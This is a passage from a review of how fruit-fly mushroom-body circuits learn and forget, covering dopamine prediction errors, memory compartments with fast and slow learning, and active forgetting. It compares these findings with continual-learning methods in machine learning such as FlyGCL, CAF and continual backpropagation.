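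These effects were small, and the researchers pooled several experiments afterwards to detect them. The memory from DAN-d1 also disappeared when they used light ten times as bright. An earlier paper, *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila*, found that activating DAN-f1 and DAN-g1 can substitute for punishment. That need not contradict the newer result, because the usual memory score combines punishment and safety learning.

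Reward neurons can have mixed effects too. *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons* (Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that activating all of an adult fly's reward dopamine neurons caused immediate aversion, but the fly later preferred the odour it had smelled during the activation. A model that treats dopamine as a single number for "better or worse than expected" leaves out these effects.

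### Do flies learn from errors?

Fly behaviour gives some support to the error account. In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* (Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues, 2023), flies divided their choices between options in proportion to the rewards each had given. A synaptic rule that takes expected reward into account can explain this. *Predictive olfactory learning in Drosophila* (Zhao, Widmer and colleagues, 2021) also reports behaviour that simple association does not explain well.

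Zhao and colleagues suggested that dopamine could signal either the error or a target that the output neuron's activity gradually approaches. If it signals the error, the dopamine response should shrink as the fly learns, and silencing the output neurons should increase learning. If it signals a target, both effects should be reversed. Webb reports that the evidence is contradictory, so both mechanisms may exist.

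Blocking provided major evidence for prediction errors in mammals, but it is hard to find in insects. An early report in bees did not clearly hold up under careful controls, and experiments that combined two odours in flies found no blocking. Crickets did show it when the two cues involved different senses. Webb points out that a mixture of two odours may smell like something new. Suppose odour A fully predicts a reward, but only half of its Kenyon cells respond when odour B is mixed in. The mixture then predicts half the reward, which leaves an error for the fly to learn from. Bennett and colleagues also show in simulations that learning from errors does not always produce blocking.

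Their model also shows what a mushroom body would need in order to compute errors. It has one output neuron for approach and one for avoidance, and the difference between their firing rates is the predicted reward. The difference between the firing rates of a reward dopamine neuron, $d_+$, and a punishment dopamine neuron, $d_-$, is the error. The ideal rule for synapses onto the approach neuron is

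$$\Delta w_{+} = \eta\,x\,(d_+ - d_-).$$

This requires both kinds of dopamine at every synapse, but in the fly, reward and punishment dopamine mostly reach different synapses. When Bennett and colleagues allowed only one kind at each synapse, their rule could only weaken connections. Eventually the synapses reached zero and the model chose at random. A constant amount of strengthening, $\lambda$, solved part of the problem:

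$$\Delta w_{+} = \eta\,x\,(\lambda - d_-).$$

The model could now keep learning, but only up to a maximum prediction, so its predictions could not distinguish a very large reward from a large one. Removing the limit required the dopamine neurons to receive inhibition as well as excitation. The later recordings, in which sugar lowered the activity of punishment neurons, fit this requirement, though they don't show that the neurons compute an error.

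Dopamine neurons could also carry an error as a population without any one neuron carrying it. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar built a network with 20 output neurons, 20 dopamine neurons and 60 feedback neurons, and used gradient steps to find wiring that let it learn from rewards and punishments. They did not require any dopamine neuron to carry an error. Individual dopamine neurons responded in varied ways, but the strongest pattern across all of them resembled a prediction error.

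### How correcting one odour damages another

A small calculation shows why the dispute matters for forgetting. Suppose each odour activates four Kenyon cells, and the output is the approach neuron's activity minus the avoidance neuron's, so weights can be negative. If all weights start at zero, training odour 1 to give an output of 1 raises the weight of each of its cells to 0.25.

Odour 2 then arrives with no reward, so its correct output is 0. If it shares $s$ cells with odour 1, its output is already $s/4$. The error rule removes this false response by lowering the weight of each of odour 2's four cells by $s/16$. Odour 1 uses $s$ of those cells, so its output falls to

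$$1 - \left(\frac{s}{4}\right)^2.$$

The loss is the square of the fraction of cells that the odours share. The overlap counts twice because it first causes the false response and then spreads the correction back to odour 1. Under pure association, the absence of reward changes nothing, so odour 1's full response and odour 2's false response both remain.

| | One shared cell | Three shared cells |
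|---|---|---|
| Odour 1 after error correction | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Odour 2 after error correction | 0 | 0 |
| Odour 1 under pure association | 1 | 1 |
| Odour 2 under pure association | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Sparse codes therefore make error correction much safer for unrelated odours. With the fly's chance overlap of 5%, fully correcting one odour would reduce the response to the other by only 0.25%. Similar odours remain a problem, because at an overlap of 74% the reduction would be 55%.

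The same example explains why error correction hurt the FlyModel but is part of Fly-CL. Suppose each odour has its own output, as each class does in these algorithms, and the odours share three cells. After error correction, odour 1 produces 0.44 at its own output and 0.75 at odour 2's, so the classifier chooses the wrong odour. With association, it produces 1 and 0.75, so the classifier chooses correctly despite the false response. In this two-odour case, error correction causes a mistake once the odours share more than about 62% of their cells. That fits Shen and colleagues' finding that weakening the wrong class caused faster forgetting, especially for similar digits.

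Training on odour 1 again can repair the damage. When the two lessons alternate, the output for odour 1, measured after each correction of odour 2, rises to 0.44, 0.68, 0.82 and 0.90 over four rounds and eventually reaches 1, while the output for odour 2 ends at 0. Fly-CL doesn't need repeated lessons because of the sums it stores. For a learner that keeps no information about old classes, the FlyModel's purely additive rule is safer.

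False responses are harder to ignore in a fly than in the FlyModel, because a fly has a limited number of output neurons and several of them contribute to the same decision to approach or avoid. A leftover response to a harmless odour could make a fly flee from food. Some correction is therefore probably worthwhile for a fly, even if it slightly weakens older memories.

### Neuromodulated networks

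Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how neurons respond or learn. In the FlyModel, the label of a training image acts as a simple dopamine gate by determining which output's synapses can change. Other models learn when to change their synapses, or use a richer signal.

Jiang and Litwin-Kumar tested their network on continual learning. After the initial optimisation, they fixed all its wiring except the synapses from Kenyon cells to output neurons, which changed only under the dopamine rule. They then presented the network with long random sequences in which odours predicted reward, punishment or nothing. Most of the synapses ended up near zero, the same problem that Bennett and colleagues found, and the network's predictions became less accurate.

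In some compartments of the real mushroom body, dopamine also strengthens synapses when the Kenyon cells are silent. When the model included this second effect, many synapses remained strong after thousands of presentations, and predictions were more accurate. But the same process can erase a memory whenever reward or punishment arrives without the odour. The test also used very few odours at a time, so it shows that the network could keep learning but doesn't show that it could remember a long list of odours.

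*Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it* (Jiang, Foyard and van Rossum, 2024) used prediction errors to help decide how to store a memory. Its simulated flies had a durable form of memory that used up energy and another that used less but faded. Flies with only the fading form avoided a dangerous odour at most 70% of the time, because they forgot between daily encounters. Flies with only the durable form avoided it nearly perfectly after about four days, but learning increased their risk of starvation. Flies lived longest when they switched between the two forms according to their energy reserves and the size of the prediction error. Each fly learned about a single odour, so the simulation did not test interference between memories.

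The best-known machine-learning method of this kind is ANML, which Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Continually Learn* (2020). It uses two networks that receive the same image. One classifies the image. The other multiplies the activity of each unit in one of the classifier's layers by a number it computes between 0 and 1. When that number is near zero, the unit hardly affects the answer. Its outgoing weights also hardly change, because a gradient step on a weight is proportional to the activity of the unit that feeds it.

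ANML's gating network first learns which units to silence, training by backpropagation through whole practice sequences to help the classifier retain what it learns. In the main test, the gating network stayed fixed while the classifier learned up to 600 new handwritten characters one after another, over more than 9,000 gradient steps. ANML did better than OML, an earlier method that prepares its features through similar practice but has no gate.

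This is good evidence that a learned gate can reduce forgetting, but weak evidence about dopamine. ANML's gate carries no prediction error and acts on the activity of units, whereas dopamine in the fly acts mainly on synapses. The gating also made the classifier's activity sparse, so much of the benefit may come from reduced overlap between activity patterns. ANML had also trained on many other characters from the same collection, which is a large advantage over a learner that meets an unfamiliar kind of data.

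## What is gained by keeping memories in compartments that learn at different speeds?

Dopamine's effect depends on which compartment of the mushroom body it reaches. Kenyon cells carry odour signals to all 15 compartments. Some compartments learn within seconds and forget within a day, while others learn slowly and retain memories for days. A fly can therefore hold several memories of the same odour at once.

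### What each compartment can learn

In *Dopaminergic neurons write and update memories with cell-type-specific rules*, Aso and Rubin (2016) measured these differences by activating chosen types of dopamine neuron with red light instead of using a real punishment or reward. Groups of about 20 flies smelled an odour for a minute while the light flashed 30 times, then chose between that odour and another in a round arena. The experiments used six sets of neurons, which together reach 11 of the 15 compartments. Three sets combined two types, because one type alone did not produce a strong enough memory.

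The table shows three compartments that behave very differently. Some of the training times come from a later summary in *Nitric oxide acts as a cotransmitter in a subset of dopaminergic neurons* (Aso, Ray and colleagues, 2019).

| Compartment | What the fly learns | Training needed | How long the memory lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ1pedc | Avoidance | One 10-second session | Mostly gone after a day |
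| α1 | Approach | One 1-minute session | At least a day |
| α3 | Avoidance | Ten 1-minute sessions with rests | At least four days |

Training with γ1pedc gave the strongest memory immediately afterward, but even ten sessions did not produce a memory that lasted four days. Aso and Rubin conclude that a memory's durability depends on the compartment, not the training. A compartment that needs repetition lets the fly ignore a one-off coincidence.

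The compartments also differ in how many memories they hold. When flies learned about two odours in turn, those trained through γ1pedc remembered only the second, while those trained through α1 remembered both. Overlap between the odours' Kenyon cells probably isn't the main cause, because activating the γ1pedc dopamine neurons without any odour almost abolished an existing memory. Dopamine in this compartment apparently restores weakened synapses whose Kenyon cells are silent, as in Jiang and Litwin-Kumar's model. Partial freezing therefore doesn't occur there, and a sparse code cannot protect the older memory. Dopamine without an odour weakened memories in four of the five selections that Aso and Rubin tested, all except α1.

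In another experiment, researchers activated the dopamine neurons of γ1pedc and α1 together while flies smelled a single odour. The flies strongly avoided the odour right after training but approached it a day later. The simplest explanation is that the flies formed an avoidance memory and an approach memory at the same time, and the avoidance memory faded first. The two memories did not simply cancel out at the start, so the compartments probably influence each other when the fly decides whether to approach or avoid the odour.

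Activating neurons with light is artificial, since a real shock or a drop of sugar affects many types of dopamine neuron at once. In *Three Dopamine Pathways Induce Aversive Odor Memories with Different Stability*, which used heat instead of light, stronger activation produced stronger memories. Some differences in initial memory strength could therefore reflect how strongly the neurons were activated. This is less likely to explain the result for γ1pedc, where the memory started strong but still faded quickly.

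### Nitric oxide speeds up forgetting

Part of the difference comes from a second chemical signal. Aso and colleagues activated punishment neurons in flies that could not make dopamine. The flies still formed a strong memory, but they approached the odour instead of avoiding it. Feeding them a substance that the body turns into dopamine restored avoidance.

This reversal occurred with the γ1pedc neurons and with a group that includes the γ5 neurons. With the α3 neurons, flies without dopamine formed no significant memory. The researchers then compared gene activity across cell types and found that the γ1pedc and γ5 neurons make the enzyme that produces nitric oxide. Nitric oxide acts more slowly than dopamine and opposes its effect on the synapse, so it shortens memories and makes them easier to update.

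A compartment that releases both signals is thus suited to recent events. *How nitric oxide helps update memories* (Green and Lin, 2020) describes the benefit as greater flexibility. It is still unclear whether vertebrates use nitric oxide in this way. *The Distribution of Nitric Oxide‐Synthesizing Neurons and Soluble Guanylate Cyclase in Relation* addresses this question in pigeons.

### Why one learning rate is not enough

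Suppose a memory store has $N$ synapses, each either strong or weak. Every lesson calls for some synapses to become strong and others weak, and each synapse obeys with probability $p$, which acts as the learning rate. If the lessons are unrelated, the clarity of a memory after $t$ further lessons is approximately

$$m(t) = \sqrt{N}\,p\,e^{-pt}.$$

Clarity is the store's response to the memory divided by its typical response to a random pattern, so a value near 1 is no better than noise. A high $p$ makes the memory clear at first but lets later lessons overwrite it quickly. For a memory of age $t$, the best rate is $p = 1/t$, so no single rate is best for both new and old memories.

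The next table is for a memory with a million synapses. In the last row, half of the synapses are in a fast store and half are in a slow one, and the output uses whichever store gives the clearer signal.

| | Right after the lesson | After 10 more lessons | After 100 more lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast store, $p = 0.5$ | 500 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Slow store, $p = 0.01$ | 10 | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| Half fast, half slow | 354 | 6.4 | 2.6 |

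The slow store also takes longer to correct. If the right response to an odour reverses, one lesson changes half of the affected synapses in the fast store, but it takes 69 lessons to change as many in the slow store. A system with both stores can respond to the reversal at once and still keep memories that the fast store has lost. But each store has only some of the synapses, so its memories are less clear than they would be if it had them all.

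### Letting the fast store decide what the slow store learns

If the two stores learn independently, much of the slow store's capacity is still wasted, because every coincidence overwrites part of it. To filter out coincidences, Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar (2024), in *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity*, propose a model in which the slow store learns something only if the fast store already recalls it. This is a form of consolidation, the process that turns a fragile new memory into a durable one.

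Let $u$ be the pattern of changes that a lesson calls for in the fast store, with +1 for each synapse to strengthen and −1 for each to weaken, and let $w$ be the fast store's current weights. The strength of recall is the overlap between the two:

$$r = w \cdot u.$$

The fast store learns from every lesson. The slow store learns only if $r \ge \theta$, where $\theta$ is a fixed threshold.

For example, suppose one lesson in every 100 is a recurring fact and the other 99 are coincidences that never return. About a tenth of the fact's appearances will come within ten lessons of the previous one, while the fast store still recalls it well. If the threshold lets through only these appearances of the fact, and is three standard deviations above the average response to a random pattern, 0.135% of the coincidences will pass by chance. Out of 100,000 lessons, the slow store will learn from 100 appearances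 of the fact and about 134 coincidences, so the fact will make up 43% of the lessons it learns from, compared with 1% of all lessons.

The filter discards 90% of the useful lessons too, so it only helps with facts that recur many times. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar measure the benefit by the longest average gap between repetitions at which the system still recalls a memory reliably. With simple two-state synapses and no filter, this gap hardly grows with the number of repetitions, $R$, whereas with the filter it grows in proportion to $R$. If the repetitions come in bursts, it grows faster, as $R^{1/k}$, where $k$ is below 1 and falls as the bursts become more pronounced. At $k = 0.5$, ten times as many repetitions would allow gaps 100 times as long.

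More elaborate synapses, with several internal speeds, can also achieve growth in proportion to $R$. The filter still improves their performance by a large constant factor, and Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar show that no mechanism inside individual synapses can do much better than proportional growth. These results assume that memories are random and unrelated, and that the system can measure the overlap exactly. The filter also helped when the researchers simulated more realistic tasks, including one in which a fifth of the lessons used 20 stimuli with fixed labels and the rest had random labels.

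The filter is nearly the opposite of learning from prediction error, because the slow store changes only when the fast store has already predicted the outcome correctly. The two rules are compatible if they govern different stores. But the filter would also exclude a very important event that happens only once, such as a nearly fatal one, and Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar accept that something besides recall must let such events through.

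When coincidences repeat several times within a short period, a very strong recall is a poor sign that a lesson is worth keeping, and the best filter opens at intermediate recall strengths. This could explain why flies, rodents and people all remember best when training sessions are neither too close together nor too far apart.

A circuit in the fly closely matches the model. The γ1 output neuron normally inhibits the dopamine neuron of α2, a compartment involved in long-term avoidance. Once avoidance learning has weakened the γ1 neuron's response to an odour, the α2 dopamine neuron can fire, so the slower compartment can learn too. This circuit allows repeated pairings, but not single ones, to form long-term memories. The recordings by Huang and colleagues revealed a similar link from γ1pedc to α3.

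Aso and Rubin instead favoured the view that compartments form their memories largely in parallel. But their method could not rule out that a fast compartment filters what a slow one learns, because it activated the slow compartment's dopamine neurons directly, bypassing any inhibition from the fast one. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar know of only this one clear case of filtering in insects, although they suggest that the fast hippocampus and slow cortex of mammals may have a similar relationship.

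### FlyGCL, step by step

FlyGCL (September 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to turn compartments into a machine-learning method. It grew out of *FlyPrompt*, an image classifier that Yan, Sun and colleagues published in February 2026. Both address data streams that the learner sees only once, in which old classes may reappear among new ones.

Yan and colleagues started from methods that add small sets of trainable weights, called experts, to a frozen pretrained backbone. They found that these methods often chose the wrong expert for an image. Accuracy remained poor even when they supplied the right expert, partly because a single output layer kept adapting to later data and no longer suited the older experts. Their method, FlyPrompt, therefore changes both how experts are chosen and the output layer. They reported gains of up to 12.4 percentage points over earlier methods.

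FlyGCL extends this design to video, language and robots. It works as follows:

1. The frozen backbone turns an input into a feature vector.
2. A fixed random layer expands the features, to 10,000 values in the image experiments.
3. A router chooses an expert. It uses the same ridge regression as RanPAC, with running sums $G$ and $S$, but it predicts which stage of the stream an input belongs to instead of its class.
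4. The chosen expert processes the input. Each stage trains its own expert with gradient steps, while the others stay fixed.
5. The expert's output layer, or head, makes a prediction, and so do two slower copies of it. The method combines all three predictions.

The slower heads are running averages of the first. After each gradient step, a slow head's weights change by

$$W_{\text{slow}} \leftarrow \alpha W_{\text{slow}} + (1-\alpha)W,$$

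where $W$ holds the current weights of the fast head. In the image experiments $\alpha$ is 0.9 for one copy and 0.99 for the other, so they average over roughly the last 10 and 100 steps.

FlyGCL can make predictions without information about the stage, but in these experiments its training uses information about when each new stage begins. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* suggests that the learner could instead switch experts after a fixed number of examples.

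### The simulated odour test

FlyGCL also tested the principle on a simulated smell circuit, closer to a fly's, with 2,000 Kenyon cells, of which 5% respond to each odour. The circuit learned 100 classes of odour in five stages, from 50,000 examples, each shown once. Here the three heads learned separately, at rates of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The scores are accuracy on all classes seen so far, averaged over the whole stream.

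| Output stage | Separate stages | Blurry stages |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 28.9% | 19.1% |
| Five experts, one head each | 39.9% | 27.4% |
| Five experts, three heads at one speed | – | 28.4% |
| Five experts, three heads at different speeds | 43.2% | 30.1% |

In the blurry version, half the classes have some examples that appear outside their usual stage. The lower scores in this version do not necessarily mean more forgetting, because a single early example is enough to add a class to the test.

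The experts account for 8.3 of the 11 points gained in the blurry version. Using three heads adds 1.0, and giving them different speeds adds 1.7. That 1.7 may not come from the mixture of speeds, because the three equal heads were tested only at the middle rate. Three heads that all learned at the faster rate, or all at the slower one, might suit the task better.

The set-up also helped the experts. Each stage contained similar odours, and the router in this simulation chose the expert whose stage had an average Kenyon cell pattern closest to that of the odour being tested. These averages would have been much less informative if each stage had held a random mix of odours. The single-head baseline may also have forgotten more than necessary, because all the networks trained with Adam, which worked badly with sparse codes in Bricken and colleagues' tests. A purely additive rule like the FlyModel's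 would have been a stronger baseline.

### Robots, and the comparison with replay

FlyGCL's largest reported gains are on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions. All the methods started from a control network already trained on 90 other LIBERO tasks. The table shows the robot's success rate at the end of the stream for each of four groups of ten tasks. Replay means retraining on stored examples of old tasks while learning new ones, and here it kept 10% of the data.

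| Task group | Best method without replay | Replay | FlyGCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 33.6% | 71.5% | 83.1% |
| Objects | 36.3% | 89.5% | 86.1% |
| Goals | 35.7% | 74.7% | 94.5% |
| Long tasks | 25.4% | 68.2% | 79.1% |

The paper's headline gains of 49.5 to 58.8 points are over methods without replay, which are weak competitors. On the long tasks, the best of them was plain sequential training. Compared with replay, FlyGCL scores 11 to 20 points higher on three groups and 3 points lower on the objects, which is still a strong result for a method that stores no old examples. When the learner could make several passes through each task, FlyGCL beat replay on all four groups, by 4 to 34 points.

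A stronger version of replay might narrow the gap. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) also tests replay on LIBERO, storing 20% of each task's data, and its main finding is that these models forget surprisingly little. The written instructions may also make FlyGCL's routing easier, since they help identify the task. No ablation on the robot tasks shows how much the experts and the slower heads each contribute.

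### How much comes from the fly?

Most of FlyGCL consists of established machine-learning techniques. Mixtures of experts, which send different inputs to different parts of a network, date from 1991, and combining the predictions of several networks is about as old. The FlyGCL paper itself describes the mushroom body as a combination of the two. It also includes a theorem that combining them helps when the gains exceed the overhead of coordination, but this follows almost directly from how the paper defines those terms.

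In the image ablations, both techniques help. In one version tested on ImageNet-R, final accuracy was 48.9% with neither, 57.8% with experts alone, 57.7% with multiple heads alone and 63.7% with both. But the image version also contains a ridge classifier on randomly expanded features, much like RanPAC's, which gains influence as the stream goes on. The ablation does not test this classifier separately, and the main image comparison omits RanPAC. Some of FlyGCL's advantage on images may therefore come from ridge regression rather than compartments.

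The experts also match the biology only loosely. In FlyGCL, the input determines which expert learns and responds. In the fly, an odour reaches many compartments at once, and the dopamine released by a punishment or reward determines which of them learn. The fly's compartments therefore resemble the heads more than the experts, because several heads receive the same signal and change at different speeds. In the odour simulation, though, the different speeds contributed much less than the experts.

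FlyGCL also leaves out the filter between fast and slow memory. Its slower heads average every change in the fast head, including changes from examples that never recur. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar's model suggests that a slow head would retain more if it learned only what the fast head already predicted correctly, at least in streams where many examples are noise.

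## When does deliberate forgetting help a learner?

Flies have neurons and proteins that actively erode memories, and flies remember for longer when researchers block these neurons or proteins. The methods described so far, by contrast, treat every lost memory as a failure.

### How flies erase memories

In *Dopamine Is Required for Learning and Forgetting in Drosophila*, Berry, Cervantes-Sandoval and colleagues (2012) trained flies to avoid an odour and tested them three hours later. Between training and testing, they warmed the flies to 32 °C, which blocked the output of the dopamine neurons in some flies and activated those neurons in others.

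Blocking the neurons for 40 minutes or more improved the memory, and 80 minutes had the largest effect. Activating them for five minutes weakened the memory, and 20 minutes abolished it. Neither treatment changed how flies reacted to odours in general. The timing within the three hours made no difference, although flies consolidate part of the memory within the first hour. The neurons therefore seem to erode existing memories, not just disrupt their storage.

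The effect came from a small group of neurons, including the one that supplies the γ1pedc compartment. Recordings from awake flies showed that two types in this group fire continually and in synchrony. Training did not change their overall activity, so learning does not seem to switch the forgetting signal on. According to the review *Roles of Rac1-Dependent Intrinsic Forgetting in Memory-Related Brain Disorders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), this activity falls during sleep and rises when flies move, so rest may protect new memories.

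Dopamine can both form and erase memories, partly because Kenyon cells have two kinds of dopamine receptor. Flies need one of them, dDA1, to learn from shocks. Flies without the other, DAMB, learned slightly less at first but still remembered the odour after 24 hours, when normal flies had forgotten it completely. Timing probably matters too, since dopamine arrives together with an odour during training but mostly without one afterwards.

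Researchers disagree about which memories this activity erodes. When Berry and colleagues blocked the smaller group of neurons, the extra memory was gone by 16 hours, and chilling the flies on ice also removed it. They concluded that the activity normally erodes only fragile memories. Another team found that blocking dopamine neurons strengthened the memories that survive chilling. *Shocking Revelations and Saccharin Sweetness in the Study of Drosophila Olfactory Memory* reviews both experiments and notes that in both, activating the neurons after training weakened memory.

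Forgetting in the Kenyon cells depends on Rac1, a protein that helps rebuild the cell's internal skeleton. Shuai, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Forgetting is regulated through Rac activity in Drosophila*, blocked Rac1 and found that early memories lasted more than a day instead of a few hours. The flies learned normally, and learning about new odours no longer made them forget the first lesson. Raising Rac1 activity made memories fade faster. *Rac1 Impairs Forgetting-Induced Cellular Plasticity in Mushroom Body Output Neurons* reports that an output neuron's weakened response to a punished odour normally recovers as the fly forgets, but not if Rac1 is blocked.

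Rac1 has a similar role in mammals. Mice normally remember an object for less than 72 hours. Blocking Rac1 in the hippocampus makes this memory last longer, and raising Rac1 activity shortens it to less than 24 hours.

### When an old association is wrong

Suppose a fly has received ten shocks with an odour, each adding 1 to its tendency to avoid that odour. The odour now comes with sugar, and each reward adds 1 to its tendency to approach. If neither tendency fades, the fly needs 11 rewards before approach is stronger than avoidance. If both lose 10% at every lesson, it needs five. But the decay also weakens memories that are still correct. After those 15 lessons, 21% of an earlier memory of a different odour would remain.

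Correcting errors could remove the wrong association without this damage, but only if the fly meets the odour again. A fly that avoids the odour never discovers that the danger has passed. Forgetting with time solves this because it eventually makes the fly approach the odour again.

How long the fly should wait depends on how fast the world changes. If an odour switches between dangerous and safe with a probability of $q$ per day, the probability that it is still dangerous $t$ days after a shock is

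$$P(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + (1-2q)^t\right).$$

For $q = 0.1$, the probability of a shock is 90% after one day, 66% after five and 55% after ten. Suppose the benefit of the food is one and a half times the harm of the shock, so that approaching is worthwhile once the probability of a shock falls below 60%. The fly should then try the odour again after eight days if $q = 0.1$, or after 80 days if $q = 0.01$.

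Brea, Urbanczik and Senn (2014), in *A Normative Theory of Forgetting*, worked out the best strategy for a simulated fly in a similar world, where an odour can bring reward, punishment or nothing. That strategy also acts on old lessons less and less, at a rate that depends on how fast the world changes. It can explain why real flies forget punishments about twice as fast as rewards. A fly can learn whether an odour is still dangerous only by approaching it, so it does better if it stops avoiding the odour early.

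The theory also fits the effect of different training schedules. Flies forget slowly after lessons spread over a long period, which suggest a stable world, and faster after a quick reversal, which suggests an unstable one. However, the theory does not strictly require a memory to disappear, since an animal could keep the memory, note its age and trust it less. Brea and colleagues show that synapses that decay come close to the best strategy, so forgetting is a simple substitute for tracking each memory's age.

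Reversal experiments provide a more direct test. Berry and colleagues trained flies to avoid one of two odours, switched the odours a minute later, and tested the flies immediately. Flies without DAMB remembered the new lesson less well than normal flies. The old memory may have interfered, but these flies also avoided electric shocks less strongly, so the second lesson may have been weaker for them. Flies with Rac1 blocked also did worse after a reversal, as Scientific American's *Not merely slipping away* reports. This result is more convincing because blocking Rac1 did not affect the original learning. But some neurons involved in forgetting have no effect on reversal learning, as Kaun and Rothenfluh (2017) note in *Dopaminergic rules of engagement for memory in Drosophila*.

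### A network that protects and forgets

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating neuro-inspired adaptability for continual learning in artificial intelligence*, built active forgetting into a neural network. They started from elastic weight consolidation. Its penalty can preserve old knowledge that conflicts with the new task, so they added a second one:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda_P}{2}\sum_m F_m(\theta_m - \theta_m^{\text{old}})^2 + \frac{\lambda_F}{2}\sum_m \theta_m^2.$$

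$L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $\theta_m$ is a weight, $\theta_m^{\text{old}}$ is its value after the earlier tasks, and $F_m$ estimates how important the weight is to those tasks. The second term protects old weights, and the third pulls all weights toward zero.

To see how the two penalties interact, take a weight with an old value of 1 that has no effect on the new task. It settles at

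$$\theta = \frac{\lambda_P F}{\lambda_P F + \lambda_F}.$$

The weight stays at 0.91 if protection is ten times as strong as forgetting, but falls to 0.09 if protection is a tenth as strong. Forgetting therefore mostly shrinks the weights that the network's old tasks hardly used.

The formula comes from treating the old knowledge as a probability distribution over weights. A forgetting rate $\beta$ blends this distribution with one that contains no knowledge of the old tasks. At $\beta = 0$ the network keeps everything, and at $\beta = 1$ it starts afresh. AFEC, a 2021 method from the same group, uses an alternative version. It first trains a copy of the network on the new task alone, then pulls the main network toward the copy's weights instead of toward zero. This more than doubles the computation needed for training.

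The full method, CAF, replaces the single network with five narrower ones, inspired by the five compartments in the mushroom body's γ lobe. It works as follows:

1. All five learners receive the same input and learn every task.
2. A shared output layer classifies the weighted sum of their features.
3. Each learner has its own forgetting strength. Training adjusts these strengths but keeps their average fixed.
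4. A further penalty limits how much the learners' predictions for the new task differ.

The five learners together have about as many weights as the single network they replace, 0.88 million against 0.84 million in the CIFAR-100 tests.

### What the gains come from

Wang and colleagues tested CAF on several image collections, including CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, and on eight Atari games learned in sequence. None of the methods could store old examples. CAF had the highest average accuracy on all the image tests, and on Atari it learned new games better and retained old ones better. But the image tests were all task-incremental, the easiest setting.

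Forgetting also helped a single network without the extra learners. Adding it to elastic weight consolidation raised average accuracy on three task sequences built from CIFAR-100. Most of the gain came from learning new tasks better; forgetting had less effect on the retention of old ones. It did not help when the network trained on all tasks together, as expected if its benefit comes from removing conflicts with earlier learning.

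The benefit of using several learners depended on how different they were. In one experiment the learners started identical, and in another they started with different random weights and had random units switched off during training. Adjusting the forgetting strengths and limiting disagreement between learners both improved accuracy, by making learners more different when they were too similar or more alike when they were too different. Some of CAF's gain from "forgetting" may therefore come from adjusting how much the learners differ, and have little to do with outdated memories.

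Splitting the network was not enough to explain the result either. CAF beat the average prediction of five independently trained networks. It also beat a separate network for each task, which is a strong baseline when the task is known. Matching the fly's number of compartments does not seem to matter much, though. On a random split of CIFAR-100, accuracy was between 72.4% and 73.3% with three to six learners. On the bird species of CUB-200, seven learners scored 48.8% and five scored 47.3%.

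The forgetting term is also less new than its biological description suggests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if its strength is tuned separately, the version that pulls weights toward zero is in practice L2 weight decay, a standard technique for keeping weights small. They found that the term worked over a thousandfold range of strengths, so the gain probably doesn't depend on lucky tuning. But the experiments support only the fairly modest conclusion that weight decay helps a network whose old weights are heavily protected.

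CAF's weights shrink only while it trains on something new, whereas the fly's dopamine neurons erode memories even when the fly has nothing to learn.

### Loss of plasticity

Even without a penalty that protects its old weights, a network can become worse at learning new things after long training, a problem called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*.

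In the Continual ImageNet test, a network learns a long series of tasks, each of which is to distinguish two classes of photograph. It trains on one pair of classes, is tested on new images from that pair, and moves on to the next. Its accuracy was close to 90% on early tasks but had fallen to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly what a linear classifier achieves. The order of the pairs was random, so accuracy fell because the network had become worse at learning, not because later pairs were harder.

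The same thing happened in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk while the friction of the ground changed every two million steps. A standard learning method performed well at first, then got worse as the friction kept changing.

This failure is different from catastrophic forgetting. Continual ImageNet never tests old tasks, so a network could forget each pair of classes once the next task began and still get a perfect score. In another experiment, a network received CIFAR-100 classes in stages and could keep training on all the earlier ones. This removed the usual cause of forgetting, yet the network ended about five percentage points below one trained from scratch on the same data.

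During the decline, the weights grow, more units stop responding to any input, and the remaining units become less varied. Weight decay counteracts the growth of the weights, and it reduced the loss of plasticity in many of the experiments. This effect could also explain part of CAF's improvement on new tasks, although its sequences were far shorter than 2,000 tasks.

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, resets units that contribute little. It keeps a usefulness score for each unit:

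$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|,$$

where $h$ is the unit's activity and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights. At a very low rate, the method picks the units with the lowest scores, gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. A new unit therefore has no immediate effect on the output, and the method protects it from another reset until it has had time to learn. With these resets, the network kept learning well through thousands of image tasks. The walking robot also kept performing well when its learning method combined resets with weight decay.

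Later work has changed what to reset and when. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2025) proposes resetting a unit after it has been silent for unusually long compared with its own past activity. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) compares resetting whole units with resetting individual weights. Resetting weights worked better in small networks and in networks with layer normalisation, a common step that rescales the activity of each layer. Otherwise the two worked about equally well.

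### Why a remedy for one failure can worsen the other

Resetting units can cause forgetting because the usefulness score reflects only recent data. If a unit is essential for task A but inactive during task B, its score falls to $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7% of its earlier value, after 500 training steps on B. The method may then reset the unit and destroy part of what the network had learned about A. The danger is greatest for sparse codes like the FlyModel's, because the inactivity that protects a unit's old memories also lowers its score.

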